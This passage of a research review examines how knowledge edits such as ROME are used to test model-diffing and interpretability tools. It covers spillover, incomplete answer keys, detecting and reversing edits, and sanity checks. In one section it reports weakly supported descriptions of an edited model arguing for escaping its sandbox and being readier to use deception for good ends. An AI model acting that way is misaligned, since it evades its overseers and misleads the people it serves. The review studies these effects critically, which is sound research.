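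### Ten edits to Llama-3-8B

Pope and colleagues made ten ROME edits to Llama-3-8B, one after another. In the edited facts, Abel Seyler died in Tirana, Mohammad Naseem was living in Tajikistan when he died, and the Kh-58, a Soviet missile, entered service in 1980. Other edits changed dates, parents and universities.

The edits succeeded by the usual criteria. Accuracy on the edited questions rose from 0.36 to 0.98, and by the same amount on rephrased versions. The score for keeping facts about similar subjects unchanged was 0.80. Accuracy on one-step consequences rose only from 0.57 to 0.59, which fits the benchmark results for ROME.

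The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs. For comparison, it includes two other modified models, a Llama model retrained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and another retrained to forget Harry Potter. (The counts come from the paper's results table, since its text swaps BOLD and TruthfulQA.)

| Prompt set | Descriptions tested | Validated after ten edits | Validated after reasoning training | Validated after forgetting Harry Potter |
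|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona (statements about values and character) | 135 | 41 | 108 | 0 |
| BOLD (openings of Wikipedia sentences) | 50 | 37 | 25 | 10 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite misconceptions) | 15 | 13 | 13 | 1 |

Editing ten facts clearly changed much more than ten answers. On BOLD, the edits produced more validated differences than retraining the whole model to reason. This is partly because the test was more sensitive for the edits, with 200 ratings per description compared with 120 for the reasoning model. But the average AUC of the validated descriptions was about the same in both cases, at 0.71 and 0.70.

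A conventional test missed nearly all of this. The standard measure for the Persona statements is the probability that the model's next word is "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it agrees. The edits moved this probability by only about 0.015 on average across the 135 categories. The two models agreed with the statements about equally often but wrote different things afterwards.

### Discovery or false alarm?

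The reports describe three main changes in edited models: a drift towards Albania and the former Soviet Union, a tendency to turn prompts into questionnaires, and a greater tendency to justify harm. The evidence for them varies widely.

The Albanian and Soviet theme is the best supported. For one group of BOLD prompts about actors, the original model wrote about their film and television work, while the edited model presented them as exiles, political prisoners or winners of human-rights awards, often with links to Albania or the USSR. This description had an AUC of 0.88. In the run that Pope and colleagues summarized, the theme drew on 15 descriptions from BOLD and 11 from TruthfulQA.

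The theme also fits the edits, which mention Tirana, the capital of Albania, and Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic. The ROME formula predicts this kind of spillover to prompts with overlapping keys. The fit is imperfect, because the edited model also kept writing about Belarus, which none of the ten edits mentions. Anyone who knows the edits may also find a match too easily. A tester could count country names in both models' answers to confirm the drift without relying on a language model's ratings. Repeating the edits with Lisbon in place of Tirana would show whether the drift moves to Portugal.

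The edited facts do not entail this drift, so it is collateral change. An answer key that listed only requested and entailed changes would count the report as a false alarm. It would also record ten misses, because no prompt was about Abel Seyler or the Kh-58 and none of the themes mentions an edited fact. A tool could therefore score zero despite correctly reporting a striking change.

The questionnaire theme probably describes the edited model's behavior correctly, but its cause is unclear. The model often answered open prompts with rating scales, answer keys or diagnostic labels. Pope and colleagues suggest that this comes from the question format of the edits. Alternatively, the edits may have damaged the model, causing it to produce a familiar kind of document. The Persona prompts already resemble a personality test, since they ask whether a statement is something the model would say.

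The reports about harm are much weaker. The table compares examples that Pope and colleagues selected from the Persona prompts:

| Prompt group | Reported change after the edits | AUC in this group | AUC in other groups | Change in probability of agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | Clinical tone, diagnoses and named scales | 0.729 | 0.607 | −0.005 |
| Extraversion | Diagnostic labels and survey items | 0.668 | 0.596 | 0.005 |
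| Maximizing impact on the world | Endorses spending all resources on ambitious goals | 0.595 | 0.557 | −0.006 |
| Escaping a sandbox | Treats confinement as imprisonment and argues for escape | 0.584 | 0.492 | −0.011 |
| Doing wrong for good outcomes | Readier to use deception for good ends | 0.583 | 0.523 | −0.017 |

The last three descriptions barely separate the models in their own group, and the one about sandboxes is no better than chance elsewhere. How low an AUC can go and still count as evidence depends on the number of ratings N:

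lowest significant AUC ≈ 0.5 + z / √(3N)

A single test at the 5% level uses z = 1.645, so with 200 ratings the lowest significant AUC is about 0.567. The correction for testing many descriptions raises this threshold. Pope and colleagues also tested shortened versions of these descriptions. The versions about impact and about sandboxes both scored 0.562, which would not be significant with 200 ratings even without the correction. The version about deception scored 0.591.

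The number of validated descriptions also depends on which model rates them. When Pope and colleagues replaced Qwen3 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the average for the edited model fell from 29 per prompt set to 14, and with GPT-5-nano it was 17. On the Persona prompts, which supply most of the reports about harm, Gemini validated between 9 and 29 descriptions depending on the settings, compared with 41 for Qwen3. The models mostly agreed on which descriptions were better, so strong descriptions are fairly likely to stay validated under a different rater, but weak ones may not.

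Each description also contains several claims but gets only one test. For example, a description of the edited model as writing questionnaires and being more willing to deceive can pass because of the questionnaires alone. GPT-5 then groups the claim about deception into a theme, and nobody tests the themes. Pope and colleagues call a validated description a statistically supported sign that the models differ, not a causal account that is accurate in every clause, and they raise the ethical shift only as a possibility.

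### General damage as an alternative explanation

Even a correct description does not explain why the edited model changed. ROME is not designed for making several edits in a row, as Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Has this Fact been Edited?*, so ten edits may damage a model whatever facts they contain. The summary by Pope and colleagues suggests such damage, reporting that the edited model looped, contradicted itself and wrote irrelevant text far more often than the original. It cites ten TruthfulQA descriptions as evidence, and also cites all ten for the drift towards Albania and the USSR.

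General damage could explain the reports about harm without any change in the model's values, because a model whose answers no longer address the question will sometimes endorse statements it would otherwise have rejected. Such damage could not so easily explain why the model's answers kept mentioning Albania.

The design cannot separate these explanations, because it compares one original model with one model that has received all ten edits. Three further comparisons would help:

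- a separate copy of the model for each edit, to find out which edit causes which change
- ten edits of the same facts with different new answers, to find out whether the themes follow the answers
- a random change of similar size to the same weights, to find out what damage alone does

The cost would be modest. Pope and colleagues estimate that generating and testing a description costs about $0.10 for the edited model, or about $20 for the 200 descriptions in a run.

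The model that was made to forget Harry Potter is the study's closest thing to a control. On the Persona prompts, none of the 135 descriptions for this model passed validation, even with 400 ratings each. Different weights alone therefore don't guarantee that the tool will produce validated differences, so most of those found after the edits are probably real.

### Causal tracing and successful edits

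Researchers use interpretability tools to support claims about a model's internals, such as where it stores a fact. They often check such a claim by changing the relevant part and seeing whether the model's behavior changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, examined this check for causal tracing, the noise-and-restore method that Meng and colleagues used to decide where ROME should edit.

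They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knows and measured how far restoring the original states brought back the right answer:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

Each p is the probability of the right answer. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" for the Space Needle was 0.923 originally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring a layer raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect at that layer would be 0.5. Hase and colleagues restored five neighboring layers at a time.

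They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers, and measured each edit's success as the share of the possible gain in the new answer's probability that it achieved. Edits did not work best at layers with a large tracing effect, as would be expected if tracing finds where a fact is stored. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

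These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible gain on average at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the conclusion also holds where success varied more. On rephrased questions, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance for ROME, and tracing added just 2.4 percentage points. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing added at most 3.2 points to the prediction of editing success.

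For many facts, causal tracing points to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20 of GPT-J, but ROME can still change them by editing layer 6. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. A tester therefore knows which weights the edit changed, but can't use that location as the right answer to where the model stored the original fact. The result doesn't prove that causal tracing is wrong either, because tracing may correctly find where information passes through the model, which is a different question from where an edit works best.

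The known effect in this study was the requested answer. Hase and colleagues checked spillover with two scores, neither of which covers changes entailed by the edit. One score measured whether the new answer also became more or less likely for a similar subject, such as Marseille after an edit about Paris. Layer and tracing effect together explained only 1.5% of the variance in this score for ROME, so neither was useful for predicting this kind of damage. The other score measured whether short texts that the original model had written about the edited subject became less likely after the edit. Later layers generally did better on this score but worse on most others.

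### Detecting edited facts

A more direct test is whether a tool can identify which facts have been edited. *Has this Fact been Edited?* tests this on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, with up to 1,000 edits for each combination of model, method and dataset. A simple classifier, trained on only 126 examples, labels each fact "edited" or "unedited" based on the model's last internal state and its probabilities for the 1,000 most likely next words.

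The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of edited facts that the classifier detected with the share of flagged facts that had actually been edited. MALMEN is the same kind of editing method as MEND.

| Editing method | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (control) | 48.0 | 46.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 |
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
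| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |

For the first row, the researchers also trained and tested the classifier on the same facts in the unedited model, where it did no better than chance. The classifier therefore detects the edits, not a difference in topic between the two sets of facts.

After a ROME edit, the model is unusually confident in the new answer, and the paper attributes the classifier's good results mainly to this confidence. The classifier may have learned only this shallow cue, so a high score doesn't show that it can detect what a model believes.

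A fact is labeled "edited" if somebody requested a change to it and the model gives the new answer to a rephrased question. The researchers dropped edits that failed this check, so the "edited" group excludes facts that never changed. They did not apply a similar check to the "unedited" group, so a fact that changed through spillover is still labeled "unedited", and a classifier that flags it is marked wrong.

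On GPT-J with CounterFact, a version of the classifier that used only word probabilities caught 96.1% of the facts edited with MEND, but only 63.5% of the facts it flagged had been edited. If the test contained equal numbers of edited and unedited facts, the classifier must have flagged about 55% of the unedited ones. The researchers also found that MEND raises the model's confidence in unedited facts, so some of these false alarms may be correct detections of spillover, but we can't tell how many from the scores.

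### Reading an edit from the weights

In later work by the same group, *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) try to recover the new answer from the edited weights alone, without the original weights, the question or the list of candidate facts.

Their tool, EditScope, turns the edited model into its own reader. They insert an edited weight matrix into the model, feed it five meaningless tokens that never change, and train the other weights in one layer until the model outputs the new answer. After training on 600 edited matrices, they test it on new ones, including edits of relations that did not occur in training. The table gives the percentage of answers that it recovered:

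| Editing method | Model | Relations seen in training | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| ROME | GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 |
| ROME | Llama-3-8B | 96.5 | 91.2 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 87.5 |
| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 83.4 |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B | 2.8 | 0.1 |

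EditScope recovers nearly every ROME edit and almost no AlphaEdit edit, although both methods make the model give a new answer. Youssef and colleagues explain that ROME makes the new answer stand out far too strongly in the weights, while AlphaEdit does not. A tool's score on knowledge edits therefore depends partly on the editing method, so a test needs more than one method.

Youssef and colleagues also undo edits without knowing what they were. They use singular value decomposition to split the edited matrix into a sum of simple matrices ordered by size, then remove the largest few, which tend to contain a ROME edit. At the best setting for each model, this restored the original next word for 94.5% of edits in GPT-2 XL, about 80% in GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, and 63% in Qwen2.5-7B.

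To check whether the whole output recovered and not just the top answer, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. In GPT-J it fell from 11.57 after the edit to 0.22 after the reversal, and in Qwen2.5-7B from 8.99 to 1.53. They measured it on the edited facts themselves, so a low value shows that the requested change is nearly gone, but not that the reversal also repaired other facts. They also tested wider abilities on six standard language tasks, where the reversed models did about as well as the edited ones. That comparison doesn't include the original model, so it can't show what the edit itself had damaged.

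One of their experiments has a complete ground truth because it tests only whether somebody had edited a given weight matrix, which the tester knows for certain. They dropped between 0 and 15 of the largest components, had the model continue 100 unrelated passages, and counted the different continuations. GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 per passage with edited weights and 1.37 with the original ones. For Llama-3-8B the figures were 1.84 and 1.36. Spillover can't invalidate this test because the claim is about the weights and not the model's knowledge, but that claim is very narrow.

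### Representation shattering

None of these studies of internals measures how an edit changes the model's representations of other entities. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) measure this in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, using a constructed world of 2,048 entities. They arranged the entities in three separate rings, each in its own random order. Each fact gives an entity's neighbor one to four steps away in one of the rings. They trained a small two-layer model on random walks through these facts until it gave the right answer for between 94% and 99% of them. A plot of the trained model's internal states also showed the entities arranged in rings.

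A ROME edit gave one entity a false neighbor in its ring. Other facts about that ring should then change, but no consistent set of new facts exists, because the false neighbor contradicts the rest of the ring. The other two rings are independent of the edited one, so every fact about them should stay the same. The tester therefore knows the correct answer for every fact about those two rings, unlike for most facts in a real model.

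To measure the distortion, Nishi and colleagues computed the distance between the internal states of every pair of entities, before and after the edit:

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

D is the table of all these distances, and ‖D‖ is its overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). R is 0 if no distance changes. The results depended on how far the false neighbor was from the true one in the ring. For the ring whose facts ROME was supposed to protect, they were:

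| Steps between true and false neighbor | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Distortion R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 20.84 |
| 3 | 75.5 | 25.32 |
| 4 | 75.4 | 27.28 |

All of this loss is collateral change. Edits that gave an entity a false neighbor one step away did little harm, but a single edit with a false neighbor two steps away erased most of what the model knew about an unrelated ring. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average. Across those edits, the distortion accounted for about 90% of the variance in accuracy loss.

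Nishi and colleagues call this effect representation shattering and argue that it causes the loss, but they don't claim to have proved it. The distortion and the loss could both result from the larger weight change that a more distant answer requires. The damage is smaller in larger models, where a single ROME edit leaves most unrelated answers intact.

A milder version does occur in Llama-3-8B, whose internal states for the twelve months also form a ring. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to make 36 false edits to the order of the months, such as making August the month eight months after January. As they moved the false answers from one to three months away from the true ones, the ring became more distorted and the model's score on a general reasoning test gradually fell. They did not check which individual facts had changed.

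If the same holds for other facts, a tool that compares activations could correctly report changes in many entities that were not part of the edit. A tester could try to limit these changes by choosing a new answer close to the old one, such as November in place of December. For most facts, however, the possible answers don't form a ring, as months do, on which to measure how close two of them are.

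## How does spillover distort a tool's score, and which tests survive it?

When the answer key lists what should have changed instead of what did change, spillover can give a low score to a tool that makes no mistakes and a perfect score to one that never examines the model. A tester can correct many errors in the key by asking the edited model about each fact, but the answers depend on the prompts and on what counts as a change. Some comparisons, such as running the tool on two identical models, avoid the problem because their correct outcome doesn't depend on the edit's consequences, but they test less.

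### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A tester edits a model so that Rishi Sunak is the British prime minister and checks 100 facts. One is the requested change. Ten others are entailed, such as the name of the prime minister's spouse, and the edit has no bearing on the remaining 89. The edited model gives new answers about the requested fact, four entailed facts and six unrelated ones, such as the prime minister of Canada:

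| Group | Facts | Changed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Entailed | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Unrelated | 89 | 6 | 83 |
| Total | 100 | 11 | 89 |

An accurate tool reports exactly the 11 facts that changed. A guessing tool ignores the model, reads the edit request, and lists the requested change and its ten consequences. The tester computes precision (the share of a tool's reports that are in the answer key) and recall (the share of the key that the tool reported):

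| Answer key | Accurate tool: precision | Accurate tool: recall | Guessing tool: precision | Guessing tool: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested change only | 1/11 | 1/1 | 1/11 | 1/1 |
| Requested and entailed changes | 5/11 | 5/11 | 11/11 | 11/11 |
| Actual changes | 11/11 | 11/11 | 5/11 | 5/11 |

The two tools tie when the answer key contains only the requested change. Adding the entailed changes puts the guessing tool clearly ahead, even though the addition seems like an improvement.

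### Three kinds of scoring error

The key of requested and entailed changes produces three kinds of error, each affecting six facts:

- **Correct reports of spillover count as false alarms.** The accurate tool loses precision for reporting the six collateral changes.
- **Correct silence counts as a miss.** The accurate tool loses recall for not reporting the six entailed facts that stayed the same.
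- **Wrong guesses count as correct.** The guessing tool gains credit for reporting those same six unchanged facts.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) encountered the first two in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They tested two tools that compare models by their answers to 1,000 real user prompts. One of the models, a version of Gemma 2, had been finetuned to assume that the user is a woman. Neither tool found this assumption, because it never appeared in the answers to these prompts. Both correctly reported that the finetuned model gave shorter and less detailed answers and sometimes broke down into repetition. A key that listed only the planted assumption would still give both tools a score of zero.

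Other fields with incomplete answer keys also have "false positives" that turn out to be correct. *Evaluating a variety of text-mined features for automatic protein function prediction* reports two that were supported by published papers, but the reference database's curators had not yet entered those findings.

A model can also do well on existing tests of interpretability tools by guessing from the input text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two tools, LIT and Patchscopes, that use a second language model to describe activations in words. They compared the tools with a baseline that was given only the input text, on questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1, the baseline and LIT, which was trained for this task, both averaged 64% correct, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With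 Ministral, the baseline averaged 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. A high score on these questions is therefore not evidence that a tool got any information from the activations.

### When the ranking of tools survives

Low scores would do little harm if they still put the tools in the right order. They do so, on average, when a tool's chance of reporting a fact depends only on whether the fact changed. Suppose a tool reports each changed fact with probability d and each unchanged fact with probability f. With the requested and entailed changes as the key, its expected recall is:

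recall = (5d + 6f) / 11

Of two tools with the same f, the one that detects more changes gets the higher score, but the gap between their scores shrinks to 5/11 of its true size. If the scores vary as much from edit to edit as before, the tester needs about (11/5)² ≈ 5 times as many edits to tell the tools apart.

The ranking can fail when tools differ in the kinds of change they detect. Consider a selective tool that finds the requested change and the four entailed changes but none of the collateral ones. The table gives F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall):

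| Tool | F1 with requested and entailed changes as the key | F1 with actual changes as the key |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Selective | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Accurate | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The incomplete answer key exactly reverses the ranking of the tools. Repeating the test with more edits of this kind would make the tester more confident in the wrong ranking.

Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, worked out the mathematics of a similar problem. They studied programs that predict missing entries in databases of facts, where the answer keys lack many true facts. Asked which sports were part of the 1956 Summer Olympics, one program ranked four correct sports above swimming and sailing, the only two in the answer key. The program was scored by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of each correct answer.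 Adding the missing sports to the key raised its score on this question from 20% to 82%.

The analysis assumes that each true fact is missing from the answer key with some probability, and that a program of strength ℓ predicts each true fact with probability ℓ. If omissions and predictions are independent, stronger programs still score higher on average, but the score rises only with the logarithm of ℓ, so small differences take many questions to detect. In its example, 35% of the facts are missing, each question has 43 answers, and ℓ is 0.7. To keep the risk of a wrong ranking at 5%, a tester needs at least 1,140 questions for a difference in strength of 0.05, and at least 28,500 for a difference of 0.01.

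If the gaps in the answer key are correlated with what the programs predict, the weaker program can have the higher expected score, and adding more questions doesn't correct this. Yang and colleagues also tested this on an artificial family tree, where they could derive all 192,532 facts. When they hid a quarter of the facts at random, some stronger programs scored lower than weaker ones. When they used one program's predictions to choose which facts to hide, the scores of other programs with similar true strength moved further apart.

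Tests with edited facts probably fall into the correlated case. A tool can guess entailed changes from general knowledge, but it can find most collateral changes only by examining the model. An answer key that includes entailed changes but omits collateral ones therefore favors tools that guess.

A tester can look for signs of distortion by counting how many of each tool's reports fall outside the key. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an account of a competition between search engines, gives similar advice about documents that nobody had judged. Comparisons were mostly stable when two systems returned similar, small numbers of these documents. When the numbers differed greatly, it recommends requiring a larger difference in scores or using measures that tolerate missing judgments. In the invented example, the accurate tool has six reports outside the key and the other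 two have none, so the tester should distrust the ranking.

### Why measuring the actual change does not settle the key

Wherever they can, testers should correct for spillover by asking the original and edited models all 100 questions and using the differences in their answers as the answer key. This gives the right ranking in the example, but the result still depends on several choices.

Which changes a tester finds depends on the prompts. Kempf and colleagues also compared a Qwen model with a version finetuned on risky financial advice. One tool reported that the finetuned model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. Whenever a pair of answers differed in this way, the finetuned model's answer was the worse one, but only 3.4% of the test prompts produced such a difference. A tester who tried 20 of these prompts at random would see no such difference about half the time (0.966²⁰ ≈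 0.50) and might mark a correct report as a false alarm.

The tester also has to decide how large a difference counts as a change. Suppose five of the 83 unaffected facts keep their old answers, but the probability of each answer falls from 90% to 60%. A key based only on changed answers still has 11 entries, while one that also counts falls of at least 20 percentage points has 16. The accurate tool's recall is 11/11 with the first key and 11/16 with the second. A more sensitive tool that reports all 16 has a precision of 11/16 with the first key and 16/16 with the second. The tester should choose the threshold before running the tools and match it to what they are supposed to detect.

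Finally, a tool that reads activations might correctly report an internal change that affects no answer, so no question would confirm it. But the tester can't accept every report of a hidden change, because some are products of the tool. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) examines crosscoders, which learn one set of features for two models and identify those that only one model uses. A common training method made crosscoders wrongly label some features as unique to the chat-tuned model, and another method removed most of these errors. But the improved crosscoder could not distinguish a new feature from an old one that had started to respond to different inputs, so it is unclear what a "changed" feature means.

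### A third label for unknown facts

A tester who can't check every fact can label the unchecked ones "unknown" instead of treating them as unchanged. Suppose the tester asks the edited model only about the requested fact and the ten entailed ones. Five of the accurate tool's 11 reports are then confirmed, and the other six concern unknown facts. If a tool makes n reports, of which c are confirmed and u are unknown, its precision lies in a range:

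c/n ≤ precision ≤ (c + u)/n

The accurate tool's precision could be anywhere from 5/11 to 11/11. The guessing tool's precision is exactly 5/11, because the tester knows that six of its 11 reports are wrong. The tester can now conclude that the accurate tool is at least as precise as the guessing tool. This conclusion depends on having checked the entailed facts. If the tester had assumed that they changed, the guessing tool would still score 11/11.

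People who evaluate search engines have long faced the same choice, because nobody can judge every document. Clarke, Culpepper and Moffat (2015), in *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments*, describe three options, all of which they say have drawbacks: count unjudged documents as irrelevant, remove them from the results, or report a range of scores. In a test of interpretability tools, removing unknown facts would be risky because a tool that reported all 89 of them as changed, along with the five confirmed changes, would get a precision of 5/5. With a range, its precision would be from 5/94 to 94/94, which shows how little the tester knows.

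If two tools' ranges overlap, the tester can't tell which tool is better. This may be one reason evaluators seldom use the alternatives. *One-Shot Labeling for Automatic Relevance Estimation* (2023) observes that measures that count unjudged documents as irrelevant are still common, although researchers have proposed several that handle gaps better.

Precision is fairly easy to measure, because the tester only has to check what the tool reported. For the accurate tool, that would take six more questions. Recall is harder to measure, since it also depends on changes the tool did not report. With 89 unknown facts, the accurate tool's recall could be anywhere from 5/88 (if its six unconfirmed reports were wrong and the other 83 facts had all changed) to 1. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) describes the same difficulty with databases of facts, where nobody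 knows how many true facts are missing.

Testing a random sample of the unreported facts can put a lower bound on recall. Suppose the tester confirms the six reports, then asks about 30 of the 83 unreported facts, chosen at random, and finds no change. The tester can then be 95% confident that at most six of the 83 changed, and so that recall is at least 11/17. This bound covers only the 100 facts on the tester's list, and a real model can answer questions about far more.

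### Hiding the request

The tester can stop a tool from guessing by withholding the edit request from the tool and the people who run it. The test questions must not reveal the request either. If they were all about British politics, the topic of the edit would be obvious, so the tester should mix in questions about many other subjects.

This stops a tool that must be given the request, but a tool that contains a language model may be able to infer it. Such a tool could correctly detect that the prime minister is now Sunak, then add the ten consequences from its own knowledge. If the answer key lists the requested and entailed changes, the tool would again score 11/11, although it had read only one fact from the edited model.

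Li and colleagues found evidence of this substitution. When the describing model had knowledge that the model under study lacked, it often answered from its own knowledge. The researchers also trained a program to reconstruct the input text from the activations. A language model given only the reconstructed text matched or outperformed LIT in four of six categories. Activations can thus contain enough of the input for a tool to answer without extracting any of the studied model's knowledge.

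The most useful facts for detecting such guesses are those where the edited model's answers differ from what the edit implies. The invented example has 12, made up of the six entailed facts that stayed the same and the six collateral changes. The accurate tool gets all 12 right, and a tool that deduces consequences from the request gets all 12 wrong. A tester can find these facts by questioning the edited model and then report each tool's score on them separately.

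### Sanity checks by weight randomization

Some tests don't need an answer key. The best known is from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's classification. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on scrambled labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

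Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps even when every weight was random. Plain gradient maps and GradCAM changed, so they passed. Adebayo and colleagues compared the methods that failed to an edge detector, which traces the outlines of objects. Its output looks much like a saliency map, although it uses neither the network nor its training data. The guessing tool likewise gives a plausible result without examining the model.

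The verdict sometimes depended on how the maps were compared. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after many layers had been randomized, and the strengths of the highlights remained correlated with those in the original map. But when the comparison also included whether each pixel counted for or against the classification, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as randomization began.

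Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned what failing the check means. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so maps for a trained and a random network may look alike even if the method depends on the network. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ, for example by placing an espresso next to a baboon and training the network to classify only the espresso. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed the check on these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a useful method must depend on the model, but they suspect that the check is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

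Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised two further objections to the randomization test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Maps score higher the more they change, and noise changes completely, so meaningless maps get excellent scores. Randomizing only the upper layers also leaves part of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can, so a faithful map should show the grass as irrelevant both before and after randomization. In tests that blurred parts of an image and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation clearly did better than the gradient methods that had scored higher in the randomization test. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomization test should not be used to rank methods.

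These objections matter even more for knowledge edits, which leave most of a model unchanged. Most of a tool's reports should therefore stay the same, but a tool that listed random changes would easily pass a test that required only some difference.

Randomization is more useful as a baseline for scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied it to sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In many settings, features from a language model with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those from a trained one (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*).

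In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the tool instead of the model. They held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values and trained the rest. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted changes to a model's behavior, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four standard designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. Testers should therefore report how a random tool and a guessing tool score on the same edits, since a high score means little if a random tool scores nearly as high.

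### Comparisons that need no list of consequences

A metamorphic relation is a fair test only if a correct tool must satisfy it. A list of entailed changes does not meet this condition, because it is a prediction about how the model will respond to an edit. When the model responds differently, the tester blames even a correct tool for the mismatch.

The following comparisons don't require the tester to know what an edit entails:

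| Comparison | What an accurate tool should report | What the comparison can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical models | No changes | Noise, or guessing from a request |
| The same two models in reverse order | The same facts, with old and new answers exchanged | Inconsistent reports |
| The original model and the edited model after undoing the edit | No changes, if the tester restored the original weights | Noise, or guessing from a request |
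| The same edit made by two methods | Different reports where the edited models differ | Reports that don't depend on the model |
| The original model and a copy with random changes to its weights | Only changes that the copy's answers confirm | Reacting to any disturbance |

**Identical models.** When a tool compares two identical models, any change it reports is certainly wrong. The tester can also give the tool an edit request without making the edit; the guessing tool then reports 11 changes that never happened. But a tool that always reports "no change" passes, so the tester must also measure how many real changes the tool finds. *DiffSpot* (2026) tests AI models that look for differences between two images of a web page, and separately reports the share of real differences found and the share of 500 identical pairs in which a model reported a difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 40.7% of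 the real differences and raised false alarms on 1.6% of the identical pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 found fewer differences (31.2%) but raised fewer false alarms (0.4%), a trade-off that a single accuracy figure would hide.

A tester can reverse the order of the two models being compared. This is like swapping the start and end of a route, the example Chen and colleagues used to introduce metamorphic testing. They also split the route partway and checked that the two lengths added up to the total. A tester can do something similar with two successive edits. If the tool reports that the first edit changed the prime minister from Johnson to Sunak and the second from Sunak to Truss, it should report a change from Johnson to Truss when comparing the first model with the last. A tool could still pass both checks if its errors were consistent with each other.

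**Undoing the edit.** Restoring the saved weights gives an exact copy of the original model, so this is a second test with identical models. It can also reveal a tool that carries results over from an earlier run. Making a new edit that puts Boris Johnson back in office is less exact. In ROME's formula, two edits that use the same key k\* combine into one:

Ŵ₂ = W + Λ₂(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ₂ = (v₂ − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

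Here v₂ is the value that ROME finds for "Boris Johnson". The Sunak edit cancels out, but the weights return to their original state only if v₂ equals the original value Wk\*. ROME's search may well find a different value that produces the same answer, and some spillover would then remain. An accurate tool should report whatever remains, so it is unfair to require it to report "no changes" after a second edit.

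A tester can make the same edit by different methods and look for facts on which the edited models differ. Differential testing in software is similar, but it gives the same input to several programs that should behave alike, whereas this test looks for cases where the models disagree. *Intramorphic Testing* (2022) names differential and metamorphic testing as the most influential ways of testing without a full oracle.

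Suppose a second editing method also makes Sunak prime minister. It changes five entailed facts, including two that the first method changed, and two of the six collateral facts. Nine facts then changed in one edited model but not in the other. The guessing tool gives the same report for both models, so on each of these nine facts it is right about one model and wrong about the other. It scores exactly 50%, as would any tool whose reports don't depend on the model, while the accurate tool scores 100%.

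This is the strongest comparison against guessing, because any advantage from knowing the request cancels out. The tester still needs measured answers for the nine facts, and the result depends on the prompts and thresholds. ROME also makes a model unusually confident in its new answers, so a tool might detect the editing method and predict the consequences from that method's usual failures.

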